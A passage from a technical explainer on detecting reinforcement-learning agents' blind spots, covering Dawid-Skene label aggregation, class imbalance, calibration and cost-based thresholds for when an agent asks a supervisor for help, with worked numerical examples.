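For example, if 48 of 1,000 states have one unacceptable label and 16 have two, p_B is 0.4 and π is 0.1. These estimates are reliable only if the constraint holds. In World A, where safe states do receive unacceptable labels, the formulas would still give World B's values and overestimate the blind-spot rate fourfold.

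With one label per state, even the constrained model is not identifiable, because the data determine only the overall share of unacceptable labels, which equals π × p_B. A share of 4 per cent could mean that 10 per cent of states are blind spots where the agent goes wrong 40 per cent of the time, that 40 per cent are blind spots where it goes wrong 10 per cent of the time, or that 4 per cent are blind spots where it always goes wrong.

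With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per state means labeling fewer states. For example, 3,000 labels could cover 300 states ten times each or 3,000 states once each, but single labels cannot separate π from p_B. In practice, the number of labels varies from state to state, and the states with many labels largely determine the estimates that the method then applies to states with one or two. This is reasonable only if the frequently visited states, which get the most labels, resemble the others.

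A driving agent with continuous sensor readings almost never perceives exactly the same thing twice, so its developers would have to group similar readings before they could count labels. Coarser groups contain more labels each, but they also merge safe states with blind spots, which adds to the representation noise.

#### Which group is the blind spots

The equations do not determine which group of states is the blind spots. If π, p_B and p_S fit the labels, swapping p_B and p_S and replacing π with 1 − π fits them equally well. In World A, this would make 90 per cent of the states blind spots, with unacceptable labels in only 5 per cent of encounters in those states.

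*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a similar model to repeated judgements by language models and excludes the mirror image by requiring the two error rates to add up to less than 1. For the agent, the error rates are p_S and 1 − p_B, so the condition means that p_B is larger than p_S. Starting EM from the average labels usually leads it to the right version, because states with more unacceptable labels begin with a higher probability of being blind spots.

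### Tests against voting and no aggregation

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the Dawid–Skene method with two simpler alternatives in Catcher. One took a majority vote on each agent state, and the other passed every individual label to the classifier without aggregating them. The later steps were the same for all three.

The researchers tested the method only on feedback with mismatch noise, where they expected it to help most. They used two types of this feedback, demonstrations without review and random states without review. For each, they tried a strict and a lenient oracle and varied the label budget. They repeated the experiment 25 times and averaged the F1 scores. The scores covered only labeled states and gave more weight to those the agent's policy visits often.

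| Labels from | Oracle | Dawid–Skene against majority vote | Dawid–Skene against no aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | Strict | Much better | Much better |
| Random states | Lenient | Much better | Much better |
| Demonstrations | Strict | Better | Better |
| Demonstrations | Lenient | About equal | Much better |

With random states, the labels were spread evenly, and the method could recover the blind-spot rate and the confusion matrix that had produced the labels. Majority voting classified most states as safe because acceptable labels were far more common.

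Skipping aggregation led to a poor estimate of the blind-spot rate. Without aggregation, the classifier learns from the share of labels that are "unacceptable", which can differ greatly from the share of states that are blind spots. If 10 per cent of states are blind spots and the agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of encounters there, a perfect oracle gives the label "unacceptable" only 1 per cent of the time. The detector's threshold depends on the estimated blind-spot rate, so this error affects every later classification.

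All three methods did worse with demonstrations, which miss some of the blind spots that the agent later encounters. With a lenient oracle, many safe states also received "unacceptable" labels because of harmless mismatches. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that an unsupervised method, which never sees a correct answer, cannot completely remove this noise. These results matter in practice because they expect demonstrations to be the easiest feedback to collect, and a tolerant human demonstrator is more like the lenient oracle than the strict one. They report similar trends in Flappy Bird.

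Majority voting is also a weak competitor when most labels in a blind spot are acceptable. A vote with a lower threshold would have been a harder test. In the worked example, flagging every state with at least three unacceptable labels out of ten gives the same verdicts as Dawid–Skene with a 50 per cent cut-off. Dawid–Skene has the advantage of finding a suitable threshold from the data and adjusting it to the number of labels. With the same three numbers, the threshold would be two unacceptable labels out of five, three out of ten, five out of twenty and 19 out of 100. The experiments show that this is better than a fixed threshold of one half, but not how much better it is than a sensible lower one.

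### Other ways to combine the labels

#### A vote with a lower bar

A developer could keep the simplicity of voting and choose the bar by inspecting the labels. If blind spots and safe states form two separate clusters, the bar belongs in the gap between them. In the worked example, with 50 labels per state, safe states would have about two or three unacceptable labels and blind spots about 20, so the gap would be easy to see. With ten labels per state there is no gap, because the counts fall steadily from 539 states with no unacceptable labels to 288 with one, 79 with two, 31 with three, 26 with four and 20 with five. A statistical model is most useful when the two groups overlap like this.

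#### Better starting values

EM can also begin from estimates that do not depend on the initial averages. Blischke (1962), in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, constructed estimates of this kind from the moments of the data. For the blind-spot problem, let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that one, two or three labels drawn from the same random state are all unacceptable. Then p_B and p_S are the two solutions of

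$$x^2-Ax+C=0,\qquad A=\frac{m_3-m_1m_2}{m_2-m_1^2},\qquad C=Am_1-m_2.$$

In the worked example, m₁ is 0.085, m₂ is 0.01825 and m₃ is 0.0065125. These give A = 0.45 and C = 0.02, which lead to the correct solutions, 0.4 and 0.05. The formula needs m₃, which also shows why each state must have three labels. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) states the general rule that n labels per item determine only the first n moments.

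Blischke showed that these estimates approach the best possible precision as the number of labels per state grows. With few labels, they can be erratic and fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it makes sense to use them as starting values for EM to refine. Spectral methods extend this idea to crowds in which each labeler has a separate confusion matrix, and compute starting values from how three groups of labelers agree with one another. Better starting values reduce the risk that EM stops at a poor solution, but they add no information about blind spots missing from the labels.

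#### Learning the map and the error rates together

The Dawid–Skene step uses only the labels on each state, not the features the agent perceives there. Two states with the same labels therefore receive the same probability, even if one resembles known blind spots and the other resembles safe states. The random forest does use the perceived features, but only after these probabilities are fixed.

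An alternative is to train the classifier and estimate the error rates in the same loop. The E step replaces the constant blind-spot rate π with π(xᵢ), the classifier's current prediction for a state with perceived features xᵢ. The M step retrains the classifier on the new probabilities.

The difference is largest for states with ambiguous records. In the worked example, two unacceptable labels out of ten gave a 15 per cent chance of a blind spot. If the classifier predicts a blind-spot rate of 40 per cent for the state's region, such as the right half of the screen in Catcher, the chance rises to 52 per cent. If it predicts 2 per cent, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Estimates for states with only one or two labels also improve, because the classifier uses evidence from similar states.

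This approach relies even more heavily on the assumption that blind spots correlate with perceived features. If a single blind spot lies among safe states, the classifier will treat its few unacceptable labels as noise, and each round can reinforce that mistake. The two-step method at least assesses each labelled state from its own labels before learning patterns across states.

#### Labels that share their errors

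These calculations all assume that the labels on a state are independent once its type is fixed. But repeated labels from one supervisor, or from one long encounter with the same van, may be right or wrong together. The same problem arises when developers ask a language model to judge an item several times, since the answers can share an error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* uses a beta-binomial model for such correlated judgements. Unlike a binomial model, this model lets the probability of a positive label vary among items of the same type, which makes labels on the same item resemble each other.

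Even a mild correlation between labels on the same state weakens the evidence considerably. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the chance of a blind spot from 70 to 39 per cent for three unacceptable labels out of ten, and raises it from 1.4 to 5.3 per cent for one. Both results move towards the blind-spot rate of 10 per cent because ten correlated labels carry less information than ten independent ones. The correlation is also a fourth unknown, so by the same counting argument the agent would need at least four labels per state to estimate it.

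Adding language models as judges would not by itself solve this problem. A model asked ten times could miss the same ambulance every time, and the Dawid–Skene method would count the ten matching answers as strong evidence of safety. Judges with different sensors, or people with different experience, would be more likely to make independent mistakes.

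## Rare blind spots: oversampling, calibration and the choice of threshold

The random forest that extends the aggregated verdicts to unlabelled states has few blind spots to learn from. If 50 of 1,000 labelled states are blind spots, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 95 per cent of the time, but an agent using it never asks for help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this imbalance the major challenge in training the detector.

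### Why a classifier calls everything safe

Classifiers miss rare blind spots partly because of the cut-off. By default, most classifiers assign whichever class is more probable. Suppose 12 of 100 similar states are blind spots and the agent's features do not separate them from the other 88. A perfectly trained classifier gives each state a 12 per cent probability of being a blind spot, so all 100 fall below the 50 per cent cut-off and are labelled safe. Because the probabilities are already correct, changing these labels requires a lower cut-off rather than more training.

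The other part is a shortage of examples. A decision tree divides the states with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether a vehicle is longer than five metres. With only three blind spots in a region, many irrelevant questions will separate them from the safe states as well as the right one does. A tree that must keep at least ten states in every group can't isolate the three. Oversampling helps with this minimum, because three blind spots with ten copies each count as 30 examples, but it adds no information about where other blind spots lie.

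Decision trees can overestimate the probability of a rare class, although researchers often describe them as biased towards the common one. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, trained single decision trees on simulated data in which about 2 per cent of cases were positive. The trees' average prediction was 23 per cent higher than the true average. With normally distributed features the excess shrank to about 4 per cent, and some of their tests on real data suggested that trees underestimated the probability instead. A developer therefore has to check, on data held back from training, whether a forest overestimates or underestimates the probability of rare blind spots.

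### Training the random forest

A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the examples and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The forest's score for a state is the average of the trees' outputs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues weight each training example by its confidence from the aggregation step.

They first choose the forest's hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the depth of the trees. They try random combinations and test each one with three-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. They keep the combination with the highest average F1 score.

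To train the final forest, they set aside 30 per cent of the labelled states, oversample the blind spots among the rest until the classes are balanced, and use the winning settings. They then run the forest on the held-out states and choose the threshold at which the share of states classified as blind spots equals the blind-spot rate from the Dawid–Skene step.

With 1,000 labelled states and 50 blind spots, the final forest trains on about 665 safe states and 35 blind spots, with each blind spot repeated 19 times. The other 300 states contain about 15 blind spots, so the threshold goes just below the fifteenth-highest score among those 300 states.

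The papers describe the search for settings as cross-validation "with oversampled data", but do not specify whether the blind spots were copied before or after the data was divided into three parts. If they were copied first, 19 copies of one blind spot would almost certainly spread over all three parts, and the forest would be tested on examples that were also in its training data. A forest that had merely memorised the blind spots would then score well, and the search would favour settings that encourage memorising. A balanced test part would also understate false alarms, because it contains far fewer safe states per blind spot than the agent will meet.

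More recent studies of imbalance, such as *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) and *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), prevent this leak by resampling only the training data within each split. The leak does not affect the threshold in the blind-spot papers, because the researchers set the 30 per cent aside before copying anything and each agent state has only one verdict after aggregation.

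### Two things called calibration

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the last step, choosing the threshold, "calibration". In statistics, calibration usually means making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that a fifth of the states with a score of 0.2 turn out to be blind spots. They justify their step with this statistical meaning, arguing that calibrated estimates let the agent weigh the likelihood of an error against the cost of a query. But moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. A state with a score of 0.8 keeps that score, which may be far from its real chance of being a blind spot.

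#### Undoing the effect of balancing

Balancing the classes inflates the scores by an amount that Bayes' rule predicts. For a state with given features, let L be the number of times more common those features are among blind spots than among safe states. The true odds that the state is a blind spot are L × π/(1−π), where π is the blind-spot rate. In the balanced training data, blind spots and safe states are equally common, so the odds there are simply L. A classifier that has learned the balanced data well gives the state a score s with s/(1−s) = L. The true probability p therefore follows from

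$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If the blind-spot rate is 5 per cent, the correction divides these odds by 19, which gives 4 to 19, or a probability of 17 per cent. A score of 0.95 becomes a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 0.5 becomes 5 per cent, the same as for a state chosen at random. Phelps and colleagues trace such corrections to Elkan (2001) and Saerens and colleagues (2002), and a version for undersampling to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015).

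In the following invented example, a detector sorts 1,000 agent states, 50 of them blind spots, into four groups.

| Score after balancing | True probability of a blind spot | States | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| 0.93 | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| 0.72 | 12% | 100 | 12 |
| 0.12 | 0.7% | 840 | 6 |

The correction changes the scores but not their order, so a rule that flags the 50 highest-scoring states flags the same ones with or without it. The blind-spot detector can therefore work with badly inflated scores, as long as it uses them only to rank states.

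The factor π/(1−π) is right only if the two classes carry equal weight in training. Weighting by confidence can make the weights unequal. Suppose the forest trains on equal numbers of blind spots and safe states, but the average confidence is 0.7 for the blind spots and 0.98 for the safe states. Blind spots then carry only 42 per cent of the total weight, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 23 per cent chance of a blind spot instead of 17. In their 2019 study of hand-offs between an agent and a person, Ramakrishnan and colleagues oversampled to match estimated real-world shares instead of equal ones, which leaves less to correct.

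#### Why the correction can fail for a forest

The formula assumes that balancing raises the scores by the full factor, as it does in some trees. For example, a leaf, or final group, might contain 95 safe states and five blind spots. With 19 copies of each blind spot, the leaf holds 95 examples of each kind and gives a score of 0.5, which the correction turns back into 5 per cent.

Developers often let the trees in a forest grow until every leaf contains only one class. Such a tree would keep splitting these 100 states until each leaf gave a score of 0 or 1, however many copies the blind spots had. Copying then affects only where the tree splits. If it has hardly raised the scores, dividing the odds by 19 makes the corrected scores far too low.

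Liu's results suggest that this can happen. He compared several ways of balancing the data on five public datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. His main measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across ten bands of predictions. In the most unbalanced dataset, where 1.4 per cent of cases were positive, random oversampling raised this error only from 0.008 to 0.010. The average prediction cannot differ from the true rate by more than the calibration error, so it was no more than about 2.4 per cent after oversampling. Dividing the odds by 70, as the formula requires when 1.4 per cent of cases are positive, would have pushed most predictions close to zero.

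Liu tested the correction only on gradient boosting, after balancing with SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial rare examples between real ones. The average calibration error rose slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset it more than doubled. Liu hypothesizes that the artificial examples change what the rare class looks like, while the formula allows only for a change in how common it is. The error could also have risen because balancing never raised the scores by the full factor.

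Phelps and colleagues found a different problem when they trained forests on wildfire records from Alberta, in which only 0.06 per cent of the cases were fires. They removed most of the cases without fires before training and corrected the predictions afterwards. The predicted number of fires should not have depended on how many cases they removed or how many features each split could use, but the highest prediction was over 40 per cent above the lowest.

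This is partly because the correction magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation, two forests with different settings had top scores of 0.984 and 0.952, which the correction reduced to 0.649 and 0.373. Two nearly identical detectors of an agent's blind spots could therefore give quite different estimates for the most dangerous states.

A simple check is to compare the average score on the held-out states with the estimated blind-spot rate. If both are about 5 per cent, the balancing has not inflated the scores, and the odds correction would make them too low. If the rate is 5 per cent but the average score is 30 per cent, some correction is necessary.

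#### Learning the correction from data

A developer can also fit the correction to held-out data. Platt scaling converts scores to probabilities with an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression allows a curve of any shape that never falls. In Liu's tests after SMOTE, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021 and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025, both below the 0.052 of models trained on the original data. Phelps and colleagues also recommend methods that learn the pattern of errors, though they did not test them on their own forests.

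Platt scaling and isotonic regression both need examples with known outcomes, and the agent has few. The 300 held-out states in the earlier example include only about 15 blind spots. Platt scaling might work with so few because it estimates just two numbers, but isotonic regression could easily fit chance variation.

The held-out verdicts also come from the Dawid–Skene step and may be wrong. If aggregation misses a fifth of the blind spots, a curve that fits its verdicts perfectly will give probabilities that are too low. Fitting the curve to the Dawid–Skene probabilities would keep the uncertainty lost in the verdicts, but it wouldn't correct errors in the aggregation model.

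### Matching the threshold to the blind-spot rate

When the number of declared blind spots equals the number of real ones, there are as many false alarms as misses. This is because the declared blind spots are the correct detections plus the false alarms, and the real ones are the same correct detections plus the misses. Precision and recall are then equal too, because each divides the number of correct detections by the same total.

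In the invented example, a threshold matched to the 5 per cent rate flags 50 states: all 20 in the top group and, if ties are broken at random, 30 of the 40 in the next. On average, the 20 include 16 blind spots and the 30 include 12. The detector therefore finds 28 blind spots, misses 22 and raises 22 false alarms, so precision and recall are both 56 per cent.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that their detectors gave equal weight to precision and recall, and so to unnecessary queries and errors. This is a reasonable default when nobody has compared the harm of the two. It also makes the detector robust to inflated scores, because the threshold rises with them.

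#### What a wrong rate does

The method depends on a good estimate of the rate. Let π̂ be the estimated blind-spot rate and π the true one. The detector flags a share π̂ of all states, so even if every flagged state is a real blind spot, it can't find more than π̂ out of π. This gives

$$\text{recall}\le\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi},\qquad \text{precision}\le\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi},$$

with neither exceeding 1. If the estimate is 4 per cent and the true rate is 10 per cent, recall is at most 40 per cent, however well the classifier ranks the states. The best possible F1 score is 0.57. An estimate of 20 per cent would allow the detector to find every blind spot, but at least half of its flags would be false alarms.

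An experiment in the 2020 paper shows how much a low estimate can waste. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained detectors on two sets of Catcher demonstrations, one from an oracle that always took the best action and one from an oracle that chose at random among acceptable actions. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each detector ranked the states. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen blind spot scores higher than a randomly chosen safe state, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

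The detector trained on random acceptable actions had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.6 for the one trained on optimal demonstrations. But the Dawid–Skene step underestimated the blind-spot rate for the first detector, which set the threshold too high for the agent to use the information in the scores. As the label budget grew, the agent earned less reward. When the researchers replaced the estimated rate with the true one, the agent could earn much more than with the second detector given the same rate.

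The small held-out set also adds sampling error. A threshold that flags 15 of 300 held-out states might flag anywhere from about 3 to 7 per cent of all states. The estimated rate also describes only the labelled states. If an oracle avoided dangerous places during labelling, a threshold matched to that rate will be too high for the places the agent goes on its own.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

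A missed ambulance is worse than an unnecessary question, so equal numbers of misses and false alarms are rarely what a developer wants. Let e be the probability that the agent's action is unacceptable in the present encounter, C_error the loss from such an error and C_query the loss from asking. If the oracle's answer always prevents the error, acting alone has an expected loss of e × C_error, while asking has a fixed loss of C_query. The agent should therefore ask when

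$$e>\frac{C_{\text{query}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

If an error is as bad as 20 queries, the agent should ask whenever the probability of an error exceeds 5 per cent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest accepting more queries where errors are worse, but don't give a formula.

The detector estimates the probability p that a state is a blind spot, rather than e. If the agent's action is unacceptable in a share q of encounters with a blind spot, e equals p × q. When the labels are corrections from a perfect oracle, the Dawid–Skene step estimates q, but only as an average over all blind spots. If q is one half and an error is as bad as 20 queries, the agent should ask in states with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a blind spot.

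The following table shows the total loss, measured in queries, for this rule and several alternatives in the example above, assuming that the agent visits each of the 1,000 states once.

| Rule | States where the agent asks | Blind spots found | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Ask if the true probability is above 50% | 20 | 16 | 360 |
| Match the 5% blind-spot rate | 50 | 28 | 270 |
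| Ask if the true probability is above 10% | 160 | 44 | 220 |
| Ask if the balanced score is above 0.10 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

The cost-based rule has the lowest loss, even though only 44 of its 160 queries concern real blind spots. In the last row, the agent treats inflated scores as probabilities. Every group, including the 840 states with a true probability of 0.7 per cent, has a balanced score above 0.10, so the agent asks in every state. It could avoid this by correcting the scores or raising the threshold to about 0.68, the balanced score that corresponds to a true probability of 10 per cent.

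When errors are very harmful, the decision depends on small probabilities that are difficult to estimate. In the example, asking everywhere becomes the best policy once an error is as bad as about 280 queries. At that point, the agent's behaviour in 840 states depends on whether their probability of being a blind spot is 0.7 per cent or, say, 0.2 per cent. Such a difference hardly changes the average calibration error, so a detector could look well calibrated and still be unfit for this decision.

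The rate-matched rule needs a correct ranking and a correct overall rate. The cost-based rule needs correct probabilities near its threshold and estimates of the two losses, and it sets no fixed limit on the number of queries. A developer who trusts the ranking but not the probabilities could instead flag only the highest-scoring states, up to the number of questions a supervisor can answer per hour. If missing a blind spot is the main worry, this limit can be well above the estimated blind-spot rate.

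### Whether to balance the training data at all

The simplest alternative to oversampling is to train on the original data and lower the threshold. Developers can also give rare examples larger weights, discard common examples (undersampling) or create artificial rare ones with SMOTE. Liu tested all of these. The table averages his results over the five datasets and both kinds of model, with F1 measured at a threshold of 0.5.

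| Training data | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE with Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

These figures offer some support for oversampling. It raised the AUC slightly, so the models ranked cases slightly better, and a rate-matched threshold depends on ranking. The small gain in F1 is weaker evidence, because lowering the threshold on the original model might have achieved the same. Liu did not apply Platt scaling to models trained on the original data, so we can't tell from the last row whether SMOTE contributed to the low calibration error. Platt scaling, together with holding back data for it, also removed the gain in AUC.

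The evidence against balancing comes from more data. Andersen and colleagues retrained models for ten medical prediction tasks, using data from more than 600,000 patients, and compared the original data with oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE. None of the three consistently improved the AUC, which fell on average by between 0.002 (oversampling) and 0.01 (SMOTE). The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

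Andersen and colleagues also summarise two earlier simulation studies. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that balancing made logistic regression overestimate the probability of the rare class without ranking cases any better, and that moving the threshold could improve detection as much. Carriero and colleagues studied several kinds of model and found that standard recalibration could not fully correct the miscalibration caused by balancing. Liu's results suggest that recalibration can work better than this, but they come from only five datasets.

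Undersampling is the least attractive option for blind spots, because it discards expensive labels. With 50 blind spots among 1,000 labelled states, it would discard 900 of the 950 safe states. In Liu's most unbalanced dataset, it left only about 50 training examples and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the small number of examples more than the balancing, because a forest trained on another sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't show which caused the error.

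SMOTE assumes that a point between two rare examples also belongs to the rare class. In the driving example, interpolating between a large white ambulance and a large red fire engine would produce a large pink vehicle. Such a vehicle may not exist, and if it does, drivers have no reason to pull over for it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest data augmentation for continuous problems where over- and undersampling do not provide enough variety, but the new examples could also be mislabeled.

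Giving a class a weight of 19 has much the same effect on a tree as including 19 copies of each of its examples. Weights avoid the risk of copies of the same example landing in different cross-validation folds, and they combine easily with the confidence weights from aggregation. In Liu's tests, they also distorted the probabilities slightly less than oversampling did.

All these methods can magnify wrong labels. If aggregation wrongly labels a safe state as a blind spot, oversampling turns that error into 19 wrong examples, and SMOTE places artificial blind spots around that state. Confidence weights help only if aggregation assigned that label low confidence. The medical studies offer little guidance on this problem, because their outcomes, such as deaths and laboratory results, were recorded rather than inferred from conflicting labels.

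Oversampling is therefore easier to defend in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' detector than in one with a cost-based threshold. Their detector uses only the order of the scores, which oversampling changes little and might improve. Neither paper reports results without oversampling, so we don't know how much it contributed. For a cost-based threshold, it is better to start with a forest trained on the original data or with mild class weights, and then check its probabilities on held-out states.

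## When the noise model is wrong

The Dawid–Skene step estimates one rate of unacceptable labels for all blind spots and another for all safe states, and it treats every label as independent evidence. Data from real driving would violate both assumptions. The agent might make mistakes in 50% of its encounters with one kind of blind spot and 2% with another, and many labels would come from the same drive or the same supervisor. The algorithm still converges on such data, but its estimated probabilities are often too close to 0 or 1.

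### Blind spots with unequal error rates

Suppose that 10 per cent of states are blind spots, that safe states never receive unacceptable labels, and that the method has estimated that blind spots receive them 30 per cent of the time. Under the fitted model, a state with twenty acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones has a 0.009 per cent chance of being a blind spot. But if blind spots of this kind receive unacceptable labels in only 2 per cent of encounters, the twenty labels lower the true chance only from 10 per cent to 6.9 per cent.

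This can change what the agent does. If an error is as bad as 1,000 queries, acting alone in this state has an expected loss of about 1.4 queries, so the agent should ask. With the fitted numbers, the expected loss is 0.03 queries, so the agent acts alone.

Unequal rates also distort the fit itself. The blind spots where the agent often goes wrong supply most of the unacceptable labels, so the fitted rate is too high and the estimated number of blind spots too low. With two labels per state and no mismatch noise, the estimated blind-spot rate works out as

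$$\hat\pi=\pi\cdot\frac{(\text{mean of } q)^2}{\text{mean of } q^2},$$

where q is the share of encounters that go wrong in a blind spot and the means run over all blind spots. The fraction equals 1 only if every blind spot has the same q, and otherwise it is smaller. If half of the blind spots go wrong in 19 per cent of encounters and half in 1 per cent, it is 0.55. The method then estimates a blind-spot rate of 5.5 per cent instead of 10, and a detector with a threshold matched to that rate can find at most 55 per cent of the blind spots.

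Ecologists know this bias well, because a bird may be easy to hear at one site and hard to hear at another. In *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) simulated a landscape where birds occupied 80 per cent of the sites and the chance of detecting them varied widely. A model with a single detection rate estimated occupancy at 52 per cent after two visits to each site, and 64 per cent after ten. With two visits, the records looked almost the same as those from a landscape with 50 per cent occupancy and a constant detection rate, so the data didn't reveal the mistake.

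*Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* points out that adding more sites does not remove the bias. Visiting each site more often does reduce it, because even sites with low detection rates eventually produce a detection. The number of visits needed depends on the average rate. In the simulations of *Empirical evaluation of the spatial scale and detection process*, with 100 camera traps running for 20 days, unequal rates distorted the estimates only when the average daily chance of detection was below 0.3. The detection rate is far below that level in blind spots where the agent rarely goes wrong.

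### Safe states that fall into two groups

Safe states can differ too, and in Catcher this did more damage. The 2020 paper tests the effect of a suboptimal oracle and a suboptimal agent. One oracle always took the best action, while the other, called the varied oracle here, picked at random among the acceptable actions. One agent had learned an optimal policy in the simulator, and the other had stopped training early. The agents learned from demonstrations without review, with a budget of 50,000 labels.

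| Oracle | Agent's policy | Accuracy of Dawid–Skene | F1, seen states | F1, unseen states | Reward | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Varied | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Undertrained | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Varied | Undertrained | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

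With an optimal oracle and an optimal agent, Dawid–Skene classified fewer than half of the states correctly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trace this to the safe states, which received only acceptable labels on the left half of the screen but often both acceptable and unacceptable labels on the right. The method could sort states into only two groups, and it separated those with only acceptable labels from all the others, so it classified the safe states on the right as blind spots.

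An invented example shows why this split fits the labels best. Suppose 500 safe states never produce a mismatch, 300 safe states produce one in 30 per cent of encounters, and 200 blind spots do so in 50 per cent. A two-group model has to merge two of these three kinds. If it merges the last two, their common rate is 38 per cent, which is not far from either. If it merges the two safe kinds, their common rate is about 11 per cent, which fits neither well, because never producing a mismatch is very different from producing one 30 per cent of the time. With enough labels, the maximum likelihood fit therefore merges the last two and gives an estimate that half of the states are blind spots, when the true share is a fifth. More labels only narrow the uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

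The varied oracle removed the problem by disagreeing with the agent everywhere. On the left half it often chose a different acceptable action, so those states also received some unacceptable labels, which made them more like the safe states on the right. Blind spots received a much higher proportion of unacceptable labels than safe states did. With few labels, this difference was hard to detect and accuracy was lower than with the optimal oracle, but with a larger budget accuracy was much higher. The added mismatch noise made the labels easier to combine because all the safe states now had similar noise.

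### Better labels and a worse outcome

The detector trained on varied demonstrations ranked the states far better, but the agent that used it earned −9.7, while the agent with the poor detector earned 44.9. The poor detector flagged so many safe states that the agent asked for help in 29 per cent of its steps, and the oracle steered it away from bad fruits long before they became dangerous. The agent with the better detector asked about half as often.

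It asked too rarely because the estimated blind-spot rate was too low, which set its threshold too high. Accuracy can be high despite such an error. If 14 per cent of states are blind spots, a method that finds only half of them and raises no false alarms is still 93 per cent accurate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not explain why the estimate was low, but one possible cause is that the agent goes wrong more often in some blind spots than in others. Blind spots where it seldom goes wrong have nearly the same proportion of unacceptable labels as safe states, so the method may count them as safe.

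Giving both detectors the true rate reversed the order of their rewards, but a real agent would not know that rate, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of demonstration. The agent used 33 per cent of its budget on optimal demonstrations, only to estimate the blind-spot rate, and 67 per cent on varied ones, to label the states and train the classifier. It earned much more than an agent with varied demonstrations alone. But the rate from optimal demonstrations helps here because it is too high, which makes the agent cautious. This overestimate offsets another error, and the two might not balance in a different task. A developer who wants a more cautious agent can lower the threshold directly, based on the losses from errors and queries, and use the whole budget on the more informative labels.

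#### When the agent is undertrained

With the undertrained agent, many safe states received only unacceptable labels, and Dawid–Skene separated the states with only unacceptable labels from all the others. Its accuracy fell to 0.388, and its estimate of the blind-spot rate was high. The agent therefore asked for help in about half of its steps and earned 53.9, the highest reward of the four.

That reward is hard to compare with the first two. The undertrained agent also does better when it never asks, because it sometimes fails to move towards a bad fruit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this an artefact of the game. The rewards in the table also leave out the burden of the queries on the oracle, which does much of the playing when it has to answer at every second step.

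The last row combines the varied oracle with the undertrained agent, which the researchers regard as the most realistic case. They write that performance was better than with either imperfection alone and that the agent queried much more often. Their figures support the first claim only for aggregation accuracy, which was the highest of the four runs at 0.944. They contradict the second, since the agent queried in 9 per cent of its steps, less than in any other run. Its reward was 17.7, well below the 53.9 of the undertrained agent with optimal demonstrations, and fell as the label budget grew, as it did for the other agent that learned from varied demonstrations. These runs therefore give little reason to expect that imperfections in the oracle and in the agent will cancel out.

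### Labels that depend on one another

Even with the right error rates, Dawid–Skene can be badly overconfident if the labels are not independent. Suppose an agent has sixty acceptable labels on one state, all from three drives, and that a different van stayed behind it throughout each drive. If 10 per cent of states are blind spots and the agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of its encounters with one, sixty independent labels would lower the chance of a blind spot to 0.02 per cent. But these labels cover only three encounters, one with each van, so the chance is about 7.5 per cent.

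Labels from one person can also share a mistake. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that human labels are independent only if the errors come from slips or inattention, not from a bias related to the content. A supervisor who occasionally looks away meets this condition, but one who cannot recognise an unmarked police car does not, because their errors depend on what is in the scene.

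This limits what one supervisor's labels can establish. Suppose the supervisor has a one-in-ten chance of failing to recognise the hazard in a given blind spot, and so accepting every error there. If 10 per cent of states are blind spots, the chance that a state is one never falls below 1.1 per cent, however many times the supervisor labels it acceptable. Under a model that treats the labels as independent, that chance would fall towards zero. Adding a second supervisor with an equal but independent chance of missing the hazard would lower the limit to 0.11 per cent, so a few labels from another person can reduce the remaining uncertainty more than thousands from the first.

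#### How far off the probabilities are

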